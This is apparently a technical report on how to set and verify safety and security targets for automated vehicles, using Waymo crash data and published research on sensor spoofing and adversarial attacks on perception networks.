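The best check from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. *Autonomous Advancement*, in Collision Repair Mag, gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), so its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. Results varied widely by city. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix, 35% in San Francisco and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

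The insurers' institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. The favourable results therefore cannot be generalised to other driverless vehicles.

### Which severities the mileage can settle

It is largely settled that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes that cause injuries of any severity than human drivers would over the same distance in these cities. The difference is far larger than sampling error, and the estimated human rate would have to be much too high to explain it. One possible source of error is Waymo's correction for under-reporting, which raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, still almost four times Waymo's count.

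The record also shows a large reduction in serious injuries, but the rate is based on only three events, so the upper end of its interval is 14 times the lower end. Waymo's previous edition, which covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025, also implies three events. The next 100 million miles added none, although Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has obtained the police report.

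Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so a count of zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of recording none.

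Whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers remains unsettled. At the national rate of 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per mile, human drivers would have about three in 271 million miles, or somewhat more if every vehicle in a crash counts separately. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would barely demonstrate parity. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, one of them in Dallas, outside the five cities. None appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human rate also includes drivers who were not at fault.

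Even this record of three events in 271.3 million miles would not show whether a vehicle met the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At the shuttle's 22 miles an hour, that distance would take 12.3 million hours. The rate would then be 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with an interval from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, which includes the target.

### Why a crash record gives no perception failure rate

Crash records don't separate perception failures from other causes. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County that the Los Angeles Times counted for 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still. Others may have involved planning errors or drivers whom no vehicle could have avoided. Crash records also omit most missed objects, because nobody was close enough to be hurt.

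The number of encounters is also missing. If Waymo's cars had encounters as often as the shuttle, once in ten hours, they would have had 1.23 million in 12.3 million hours. Assuming every missed detection injured someone, the miss rate would be 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter if misses caused all seven pedestrian injuries. If they caused none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. With ten times as many encounters, both figures would be a tenth as large. To measure the miss rate, an operator has to search its recordings for people the vehicle should have detected, including those it passed without harm.

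### When a result stops counting

The rule of three applies to a fixed system in fixed conditions. If the operator retrains the shuttle's network every three months, each version accumulates only 1 million hours across the whole fleet. If no serious injuries occur in that time, the upper bound on their rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 30 times the limit. Developers can run a new version on old recordings to check that it still detects everyone the old version did, but this can reveal only failures in situations that have already been recorded.

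A safety record may not apply to new places or vehicles. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driving without a human driver in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was testing its latest system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Its record in five other cities is relevant evidence, but it does not measure the safety of the new service. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

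A change in weather alone can push the rate of missed detections over the limit. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect one person in a million in dry weather and 50 in a million in rain. If 1% of encounters happen in rain, the average rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. In a town where 10% of encounters happen in rain, the average is 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the limit.

A test target should therefore state the mix of conditions as well as the number of hours. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, criticise the current practice of setting a number of hours or miles without minimum requirements for the scenarios covered. To set such requirements, developers can start with the triggering conditions they must identify under ISO 21448.

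Developers can also spoil a test by using it to improve the network. A network that misses one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of missing no one in 3,000 encounters. If a team tries 20 such networks on the same encounters and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even though none is better than the others. Werling and colleagues therefore keep the final test data separate and recommend restricting developers' access to them.

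Finally, the reference data have to be more accurate than the limit. If human labellers make one mistake in 10,000 encounters, a test of 1.5 million contains about 150 mistakes, while a network at its limit misses only three people. Testers can examine every apparent miss by hand, but they won't find people whom both the network and the labeller overlooked. For localisation, the shuttle needs a standard deviation of 4.7 cm. If the reference system had an independent error of 5 cm, a shuttle that just met this requirement would have a measured standard deviation of √(4.7² + 5²) = 6.9 cm and would fail the test. If the reference used the same faulty map as the shuttle, the shared error would cancel out and the shuttle could pass when it should fail.

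### Field monitoring and withdrawal

No test before release can cover everything, so monitoring has to continue in service. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that BMW may have overlooked hazardous scenarios, and that automated vehicles may change how often some scenarios occur. They describe a team that works around the clock to examine every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, predefined criteria require the system to be shut down there immediately.

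Injuries are too rare to be the main signal. At its full harm budget, the shuttle fleet would cause an average of 0.4 serious injuries a year, so there is a 33% chance of at least one in any year even if the shuttles meet their target. The operator can learn much faster from events that happen daily. The following triggers are illustrative and assume a fleet that drives about 11,000 hours a day and has two detection channels that each miss one person in 1,000.

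| Signal | Expected number | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation alarms in the whole fleet | 110 a day | 152 in a day | Look for a common cause, such as a map or software update |
| Localisation alarms on a street with 1% of the driving | 1.1 a day | 8 in a day | Close the street to the shuttles |
| People detected by only one channel | 2.2 a day | 10 in a day | Stop service in the conditions concerned |
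| Undetected excursions found later in recordings | 4 a year | 3 in a month | Withdraw the software version |
| Person hit without any braking | At most 0.8 a year | 1 | Stop the fleet until investigators find the cause |

If alarms were independent, a fleet operating normally would reach the first trigger by chance about once in 30 years. If the alarm rate rose by half, the fleet would reach it on most days. Real alarms cluster in fog or after roadworks, so the operator should adjust the thresholds to the variation it sees during the first months of service. The last trigger is there because the same network drives every shuttle, and until investigators know why the network missed one person, the operator can't rule out that it will miss another for the same reason. This trigger has no statistical basis, since one such collision would be compatible with the limit.

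## Setting requirements when someone attacks the sensors

Road tests and field records show how often the shuttle meets inputs that make it fail. An attacker can search for such inputs and present them on purpose, so an input that is rare in ordinary traffic can occur at every update for as long as the attack lasts. Such inputs may exist even if the shuttle has run for millions of hours without a failure.

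Attackers can also find a variant that the monitor misses and reuse it. Suppose the shuttle's monitor misses 2% of all attack variants, and someone tries 100 variants on a similar vehicle in a private yard. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one variant gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. If the attacker then uses only that variant, the monitor detects none of the attacks, although it detected 98% of variants in its test. All thousand shuttles run the same software, so the variant may work on every one of them on the same afternoon. An average rate would not reveal such an event, because forty undetected excursions in one afternoon every ten years average four a year, which is exactly what the fleet's limit allows.

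Engineers can write the requirement as an expected rate, as a limit for a stated kind of attacker, or as a bound on the error that can go undetected during an attack.

### An expected rate of successful attacks

An expected rate treats attacks like any other cause of failure:

undetected excursions per hour = attacks per hour × share that are effective × share that go undetected

Suppose someone attacks a shuttle's localisation once every 10,000 hours, and half of the attacks would push the error past the alert limit (both figures are illustrative). Without a detector, attacks would push the error past the limit 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. To keep that rate within 10⁻⁶ per hour, the detector must catch at least 98% of these attacks. If natural errors use half of the 10⁻⁶ allowance, it must catch at least 99%.

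| Attacks on one shuttle | Attacks on the fleet per year | Detection needed | Detection needed if natural errors use half the limit | Excursions per hour with 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 40,000 | 99.98% | 99.99% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 400 | 98% | 99% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 4 | None | None | 10⁻⁸ |

If the estimated attack frequency is wrong by a factor of 100, the shuttle may need no detector, or one that misses only one attack in 5,000. At the highest frequency, even a perfect detector would cause enough stops to use up the whole allowance for justified localisation stops.

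An expected rate has the same unit as the rest of the harm budget, so the operator can add it to the contribution from natural errors and see whether money is better spent on an attack detector or on the localiser. But a new service has no record of attacks from which to estimate their frequency, and that frequency can jump when someone publishes a working method or fall when a good detector discourages imitators. It can also depend on how the vehicle drives. In the scenario of Malone and colleagues, an attack is seven times as likely at one speed as at the other.

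The harm per excursion is also uncertain. The shuttle's budget is based on one serious injury per 100 undetected excursions, a figure for errors at random places, but an attacker can wait for an oncoming bus. If one undetected excursion in ten then causes a serious injury, and natural errors still use half the budget, detection has to reach 99.9% instead of 99%.

### A limit for a stated attacker

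A conditional limit caps the probability that an attack causes harm, given an attacker with stated access and equipment, and leaves out how often attacks occur. For the shuttle, the attacker might be someone at the roadside with one laser device who can buy the same model of lidar but has no access to the shuttle's software. The limit could be an undetected excursion in at most 1% of attempts. This is the same performance as before, since half of the attacks are effective and 2% of those go undetected, but the requirement stays valid if attacks become more common.

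Testers can also check the limit on how often attacks succeed. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a success support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, whereas checking the limit on excursions takes 3 million hours of driving. The attempts have to be as good as a real attacker's. A team that replays one recorded attack 300 times has tested only one input. Testers should be free to study each result and change the attack, and the limit should apply to the best attack they find, not the average.

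The operator can still connect this limit to the harm budget. If each attack has a 1% chance of causing an excursion, excursions stay within 10⁻⁶ per hour as long as there is less than one attack per 10,000 hours, or about 400 a year across the fleet. The shuttles log the attacks they detect, so the operator can check whether the attack rate stays below that level. The main weakness is that the description of the attacker goes out of date, and a limit written for an attacker with one laser gives no assurance if a later attacker uses three.

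### A bound on the hidden error

A worst-case bound is the furthest an attack can shift the reported position before the system detects it, whatever the attacker does. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) offers a starting point with a method that compares satellite data with a car's own sensors and sets the alarm threshold at the largest disagreement seen between them. This threshold should keep false alarms rare, but an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the disagreement below it. If the shuttle compared only speeds, an undetected difference of 0.1 m/s would shift its reported position by the whole alert limit of 0.28 m in 2.8 s.

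The check therefore has to compare positions as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the shuttle passes magnetic markers in the road, which fix its sideways position to within 0.05 m. Between markers it uses wheel sensors and a gyroscope, with a heading error of at most 0.1° (0.00175 radians). It raises an alarm when this estimate and the main localiser differ by more than 0.12 m. The largest hidden error is then

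threshold + marker error + distance since the last marker × heading error

With markers every 30 m, the hidden error could reach 0.12 + 0.05 + 30 × 0.00175 = 0.22 m before any alarm. A gentle stop takes another 30 m and adds 0.05 m, so the error ends at 0.27 m, just inside the alert limit. With markers every 100 m, the hidden error could reach 0.34 m before any alarm.

This calculation resembles the protection level for a faulty landmark, but every term has to be a true maximum, because an attacker can wait until the gyroscope's error is largest. The bound can be calculated without knowing how often attacks happen or which methods attackers use, but it is valid only if at least one source of position is out of the attacker's reach. Magnets may not meet this condition, because a determined person could bury extra ones.

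HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport department on low-speed automated vehicles, takes a similar approach to radio signals. It recommends that a vehicle using wireless data remain safe even if the signals are lost or corrupted, by accident or on purpose, so the designer in effect assumes that an attack will happen.

### Interference with satellite positions

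Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both affect real navigation. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a 2022 press report that GPS interference led the American aviation authority to reroute air traffic in Texas, and that experts could not identify the cause. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two aircraft to turn back. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected interference with its satellite positioning.

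The Finnair crews knew they could not rely on the signal, so the service lost availability but not integrity. If the analysts are right, the grounding was an integrity failure. The rate of spoofing also changes quickly. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. It makes sense to use an expected rate for interference this common, as long as the operator keeps updating it.

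A road vehicle can compare satellite positions with readings from other sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, that such fusion weakens satellite spoofing. They add that noise and incomplete knowledge of the target often limit the attacker's precision to metres. Imprecise attacks still threaten the shuttle, because a one-metre error is more than three times its alert limit, even if the attacker cannot control that error.

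Fusion can also fail at particular moments. The survey describes a 2020 attack by Shen and colleagues in which the attacker waits until the satellite position outweighs the other inputs, then lets the error grow. Shen and colleagues tested it on six recorded drives and reported that at least 97% of attempts would have taken the vehicle off the road. The attacker has to keep up the false signal throughout, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues regard as the main practical obstacle.

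Lidar localisation is vulnerable too. In road experiments with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used malicious laser light to cause position errors of more than 4.2 m in three common lidar localisation algorithms. That is 15 times the shuttle's alert limit. The researchers chose the attack position by calculating where the match between lidar data and map was easiest to disturb, so the result does not represent an average location.

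### False and missing objects

The same kind of laser can make a lidar miss real objects or report false ones. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) describes a roadside device that tracks an approaching car with an infrared camera and fires laser pulses at its lidar. The tests, the most realistic as of 2025, used a real car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road. Against one recent lidar, the device hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away.

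At 40 km/h, slightly above the shuttle's speed, the attack hid the pedestrian all the time down to 20 m and 76% of the time between 20 and 10 m. The shuttle's last braking point is at 17.5 m, so a lidar channel with these results would have only two images in which to detect the pedestrian before then. Even if misses were independent, the channel would have a 58% chance of missing the pedestrian in both.

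The results were less clear for a second lidar, which varies the spacing of its pulses so that it can recognise them. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 m, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack, so the 50% is no evidence of an effect. Between 30 and 40 m the attack clearly worked, with a success rate of 87% compared with a miss rate of 47% without the attack.

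Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by the open-source program Autoware.ai. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car, though it normally stopped 7 m before it. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there while the attack lasted. These tests covered the whole chain from sensor to brakes, but the vehicle relied on lidar to detect obstacles and moved much more slowly than the shuttle.

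Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used recorded Waymo drives to simulate attacks on nine detectors. The detectors accepted between 7% and 54% of false vehicles, depending on the network and the strength of the attack. In images where the attack took effect, they missed between 50% and 100% of the targeted real vehicles. One detector combined lidar with a camera that was not attacked, but it still accepted up to 37% of false vehicles and missed at least 68% of the targeted real ones.

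Ordinary test scores did not reveal this problem. The network that accepted 54% of false vehicles had an average precision of 74.4 without the attack and 74.1 with it. Networks with better ordinary scores tended to lose fewer real vehicles but accept more false ones. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method leads networks to accept spoofed objects. Developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to provide more examples, and these pasted objects resemble spoofed ones.

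The effect faded quickly once the attack stopped. For a network that combines four successive images, one attacked image raised the share of lost vehicles from zero to about 47%, and four raised it to about 90%. The first clean image lowered the share to about 15%. But each simulated attack window lasted 3.2 s, in which the shuttle travels 32 m, more than the 22.5 m it has for detecting a pedestrian visible from 40 m. The researchers have yet to confirm their results with real attack hardware. They also counted a vehicle as lost if the network placed the box around it too far from its true position, so these shares may overstate how often the shuttle would miss a vehicle when deciding whether to brake.

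### Why many laboratory attacks fail on whole vehicles

Attacks on traffic sign recognition can succeed much less often in commercial cars than in laboratory tests. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put printed patches on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove four commercial car models past them. In the original papers, these attacks hid the sign from networks they weren't designed against 51.6% of the time on average. In the commercial cars, the overall success rate was 6.67%, and 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car had no effect.

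The other two combinations, which both used stop signs and the same car model, worked every time. The average of 6.67% is therefore the wrong figure for a security requirement, because an attacker who knows which patch works on that car will use it and succeed far more often. The results for the combinations that failed are also uncertain, because the researchers drove each combination only three times, at 5 mph in sunshine. Zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence.

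One probable reason for the failures is that three of the four car models remember a sign until they have passed it. In one test, they still remembered a sign 60 s after it had disappeared. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A false sign has to fool the car only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten such moments gives it a 65% chance overall. A long memory in the shuttle's tracker would also protect a pedestrian whom an attacker briefly hides, but preserve a false one.

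Other parts of a vehicle can also keep perception errors from affecting how it drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could have no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

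Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 published attacks on detection or localisation and found that researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines sensors. The others may fail on a real vehicle, but they might also work if adapted to one, which their designers may have had no reason to do yet. Only attack attempts on the complete shuttle can show that it meets a conditional limit.

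### Attacks on several channels

Redundancy protects the shuttle from accidents because a camera and a lidar rarely miss the same person. But an attacker can make every failure a common-cause failure for as long as the attack lasts.

The detection limit allows the shuttle to rely on a single channel in one encounter out of 1,000, so attacks could disable the lidar in 400 of the fleet's 400,000 encounters a year without exceeding the limit. It allows an attack to blind both channels in only one encounter in a million, or once every two and a half years across the fleet.

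One device is sometimes enough to attack two sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a specially shaped physical object that both camera and lidar detectors fail to recognise, and a lidar attack designed to outweigh the camera data when the software combines data from both sensors. Sato and colleagues point out that only one lidar is likely to cover each area around a vehicle, so having several may not help much either.

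An attacker can also exploit the links between channels. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a network that combines lidar and cameras, and the network missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. In another demonstration, they shifted the vehicle's own position data by less than a metre, and the prediction software wrongly expected another car to accelerate towards the vehicle, although detection was working correctly. Both are single examples from recorded data, but they are a good reason to test the shuttle's detection and planning during attacks on its localisation, as well as testing each channel separately.

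### Feasibility instead of probability

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard, engineers identify what an attacker could manipulate and rate the possible damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then rate the feasibility of each route of attack as high, medium, low or very low, but do not have to estimate how often attacks will occur. In one method in the standard, engineers assign points for the preparation time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. More points mean more effort and so lower feasibility. On the example scale in an annex, up to 13 points means high feasibility and 25 or more means very low.

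The table applies that scale to three attacks. The scores are illustrative.

| | Printed patch on a sign | Laser device built by a research team | The same device sold as a kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4** | **36** | **12** |
| **Feasibility** | High | Very low | High |

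The main argument for rating feasibility is that engineers can judge how hard an attack is much better than how many people will want to try it. But ratings go out of date, as the laser device shows. They also can't be added together, so twenty attack routes rated as low feasibility give an operator no total to compare with 10⁻⁶ excursions per hour.

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. The manufacturer must have a certified process for finding, assessing and treating risks, and must keep monitoring for attacks once the vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 for the assessment. The regulation lists false satellite messages among the threats, but it sets no permitted rate of successful attacks. A vehicle can therefore be approved without anyone showing that the harm from attacks fits within its harm budget.

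### Joining the safety and security targets

Analysts in both disciplines can start from the same harmful event, such as an undetected excursion, and identify the faults and attacks that could cause it. To combine their results quantitatively, the operator can assign each feasibility rating a planning frequency and a share of the safety limit. In this illustrative table, attacks may account for 5 × 10⁻⁷ excursions per hour, half of the shuttle's limit, divided into four equal shares.

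| Feasibility | Assumed attacks per hour | Attacks on the fleet per year | Undetected excursions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻⁴ | 400 | 1 in 800 attacks |
| Medium | 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 1 in 80 attacks |
| Low | 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 1 in 8 attacks |
| Very low | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | No limit from the budget |

The weakest step is estimating how often an attack will happen from how feasible it is, since an easy attack that benefits nobody may never happen. But the last column gives testers a conditional limit, and the operator can compare the third column with the fleet's logs. If the shuttles record 100 easy attacks in a month instead of the expected 33, the limits must be stricter.

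In the bottom row, every attack could succeed without exceeding its share. That would be tolerable for a random fault, but a successful attacker can repeat the attack the next day on any of a thousand shuttles. For these attacks the operator should rely on a worst-case bound, such as a guarantee that no false satellite signal can leave an error of more than 0.22 m undetected.

Safety and security can also conflict, because stopping, the obvious response to a suspected attack, may be what the attacker wants. At one serious injury per million gentle stops, a jammer that made all thousand shuttles stop gently at once would cause an expected 0.001 serious injuries from the stops themselves. Shuttles stranded on tram tracks or outside a fire station could cause far more harm. The requirement should therefore also limit how many vehicles a single attack can stop.

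## How good an attack detector must be

An attack detector's *true-positive rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. At one attack in 10,000 hours, the shuttle's detector must catch 98% of attacks. Malone and colleagues found that a robot benefited greatly from a detector that flagged only 75% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 25% of normal ones. The two true-positive rates differ mainly because the robot was attacked much more often and the researchers judged it by its average error.

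### A robot under constant attack

The experiment used camera images that a wheeled robot had recorded on two routes at a university in Brisbane. According to *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, which describes the recordings, the test routes were 70 m through an office and 160 m across the campus, and the robot took 10 images a second while moving at an average of 0.5 m/s. That makes roughly 1,400 images in the office and 3,200 on the campus. The researchers tested three place-recognition networks, AP-GeM, NetVLAD and SALAD.

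Malone and colleagues divided each route into zones and gave the robot two speeds, fast and slow, one of which was safe in each zone. An attacker altered 10% of images at the safe speed and 70% at the unsafe one. The robot had no information about the zones or their safe speeds. Speed represented any choice that affects exposure to attack, such as which sensor or road to use. They repeated the run with 100 random layouts of safe speeds on each route.

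A place-recognition network describes an image with a long list of numbers called features. Each attack replaced 10% to 50% of the features with a constant, random values, values from an earlier camera image, or values from a stored image of the route. The first three did little damage, because random changes to a long list barely affect which stored image is the closest match. Values from a stored image were much more harmful, because they made the current place resemble another one. This attack did the most damage in the office, probably because its corridors already looked alike.

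The researchers used random draws to simulate five detectors instead of testing a real one. The detectors had true-positive rates of 50%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and each one's false-positive rate was one minus its true-positive rate. The robot could reject a position whenever the detector raised an alarm. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms. For comparison, a robot without a detector drove at the fast speed throughout.

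In the office, the 75% detector cut AP-GeM's mean error from 0.83 m to 0.42 m. Across all three networks and both routes, it cut mean error by between 42% and 60%. But AP-GeM's median error fell only from 0.10 m to 0.09 m, and its largest error stayed at 34.67 m, about half the length of the route. Even the 95% detector left the largest error unchanged in three of the six combinations of network and route, and lowered it by at most about 8% in the others.

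### Why 75% helped and 50% did not

The robot chooses its speed by counting alarms, which come from both attacked and normal images:

alarm rate = share attacked × true-positive rate + share not attacked × false-positive rate

The 75% detector flags 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of images at the safe speed and 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% at the unsafe one. In a trial of ten images at each speed, it raises on average three alarms at the safe speed and six at the unsafe speed, and the robot chooses correctly about 91% of the time. The 50% detector flags half of all images at either speed, so the robot does no better than choosing at random.

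Choosing the right speed reduces the number of attacks:

share of images attacked = 0.1 + 0.6 × share of time at the unsafe speed

Without a detector, the robot spends about half its time at the unsafe speed, so the attacker alters 40% of its images. The table's last column gives the published mean errors for AP-GeM in the office, and the four columns before it are calculated. The calculation assumes that the alarm count restarts after each trial and that the robot breaks ties at random and stays in one zone.

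| Attacks flagged | Normal images flagged | Alarms, safe speed | Alarms, unsafe speed | Correct choice of speed | Images attacked | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | – | – | 40% | 0.83 m |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.84 m |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 54% | 70% | 32% | 0.59 m |
| 75% | 25% | 30% | 60% | 91% | 23% | 0.42 m |
| 85% | 15% | 22% | 64% | 98% | 20% | 0.35 m |
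| 95% | 5% | 14% | 68% | Over 99% | 17% | 0.30 m |

Above 75%, a better detector brings smaller gains because the robot already chooses the right speed nearly every time. The attacked share also can't fall to 10%, because the robot has to stay at the unsafe speed for ten images in every trial.

Rejecting flagged positions also helps. If the published means cover only accepted positions, the 75% detector reduces the attacked share of those positions from 40% to about 9%. A simple model fitted to the errors without a detector and with the 95% detector then gives errors of 0.61 m, 0.41 m and 0.34 m for the 60%, 75% and 85% detectors, close to the published figures. In the same model, changing speed alone would have reduced the mean error to 0.60 m, and rejecting positions alone would have reduced it to 0.53 m.

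The detector hardly changes the median, because most images are normal anyway, or the maximum, because a single undetected attack can produce it. In the office, the 95% detector would miss about a dozen attacks per run, or more than a thousand over the 100 layouts. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* found a similar pattern with a real monitor for natural errors. With NetVLAD, the monitor reduced the mean error from 3.51 m to 1.16 m, but the largest error was still 99 m.

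The 75% figure is not a minimum for this robot either. The alarm rates at the two speeds differ by 0.6 × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate), so a detector that flags 60% of attacks and 10% of normal images produces the same difference of 30 percentage points. The experiment never varied the true-positive and false-positive rates independently.

### When the vehicle counts as lost

Malone and colleagues also assumed that the robot is lost once attacks affect more than a set share of a run. With that threshold at 50%, the robot without a detector completed 75% to 95% of runs, depending on the network and route, and robots with any of the simulated detectors completed every run. With the threshold at 33%, the robot without a detector completed only 10% to 20% of runs, while robots whose detectors flagged more than 60% of attacks typically still completed every run.

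The formula for the attacked share explains most of this. The share exceeds 50% only if the robot spends more than two thirds of its time at the unsafe speed, which happens only in unlucky layouts. It stays below 33% only if the robot spends less than 38% of its time at that speed, which a fixed-speed robot does only in lucky layouts. The 75% detector keeps the share near 23%, below both thresholds.

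At the 50% threshold, every run succeeded even with the uninformative detector. This detector raises ten alarms in about 20 images, so the robot keeps switching speed at random and spends close to half its time at each speed. The attacked share stays near 40% in every run. A test at this threshold therefore can't distinguish a useful detector from frequent random switching. The threshold is also an assumption about when a robot would be lost, since the researchers did not simulate a robot going off course.

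### From constant attack to ordinary service

With 40% of images under attack, two out of three alarms from the 75% detector are correct. On the shuttle, however, at 10 images a second, a false-positive rate of 25% would produce 9,000 false alarms an hour, or 90 million in 10,000 hours. If the one attack expected in that time lasted ten seconds, the detector would raise about 75 true alarms, so only one alarm in 1.2 million would be correct.

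The detector would also miss too many attacks. Of the 5 × 10⁻⁵ attacks per hour that would push the shuttle's position error past its alert limit, it would miss 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, which is 12.5 times the permitted rate of excursions. Detecting 75% of attacks would be enough only if attacks came at most once every 125,000 hours, or 32 times a year across the fleet, and natural errors caused no excursions.

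These calculations count whole attacks, whereas the simulated detectors worked on single images. This matters because one accepted image can move the reported position to another street. Suppose an attack lasts one second and contains ten altered images, any of which would cause such an error if accepted. If detections are independent, a detector that flags 75% of altered images will flag all ten only 5.6% of the time, so 94% of attacks get through. To stop 98% of such attacks, it would have to flag 99.8% of altered images.

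Combining alarms over a longer period makes a weak detector much more reliable, provided its errors are independent. If the shuttle raised an alarm only when the 75% detector flagged at least 50 of 100 successive images, it would raise a false alarm about once in 40,000 hours and detect almost every attack that lasted the whole ten seconds. But the shuttle travels 100 m in ten seconds, and its limit on unsafe time allows only 0.4 s to detect a drift.

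Independence is also the experiment's weakest assumption. A real detector's misses would probably persist from image to image, as a perception network's do. In the extreme case, the detector misses every image altered by a certain method. With a false-positive rate of 25%, it then flags 22.5% of images at the safe speed but only 7.5% at the unsafe speed, where fewer images are normal, so the robot would usually choose the unsafe speed.

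Applying the attacks to the features was another simplification. Someone at the roadside can alter what the camera sees, but would need access to the robot's software to change the features directly. A detector that examines the camera image would also miss such an attack, because the image is unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that even a weak detector can help a robot choose between options in a hostile place, but it doesn't show that such a detector can keep rare large errors within a limit.

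### Attacks calculated from the network

Malone and colleagues separately tested a more realistic attack, the *fast gradient sign method*, on 3,876 images from the Oxford RobotCar recordings of city drives. The method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a network's output, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the output worse. The researchers calculated the changes for the network MixVPR and gave the same altered images to three other networks.

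| Network | Mean error, normal → attacked | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (the target) | 2.86 → 353.5 m | 1 → 8 m | 2,993 → 3,742 m |
| NetVLAD | 103.6 → 338.6 m | 1 → 3 m | 3,584 → 3,758 m |
| AP-GeM | 50.8 → 118.0 m | 1 → 2 m | 3,172 → 3,172 m |
| SALAD | 1.80 → 2.43 m | 1 → 1 m | 1,793 → 315 m |

The attack harmed the targeted network most and SALAD least. SALAD's mean error rose by only 0.63 m, but the share of its matches within 3 m of the true position fell from 84.8% to 67.9%. Its largest error was smaller under attack, but a maximum depends on a single image. The researchers calculated the attack using the true positions, which a real attacker may not know, so they treat the results as the greatest effect this method could have.

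All four networks made errors of more than a kilometre without any attack. Even a perfect attack detector would raise no alarm for these errors, so it can't replace the shuttle's monitor for natural errors.

SALAD may be vulnerable to an attack designed for it, even though it resisted one designed for another network. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two networks built on the same image model as SALAD. Their attacker has a copy of the network and the features of the stored images, and can change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. The attack reduced the share of images whose best match was correct to 0.2% or less on all four test collections.

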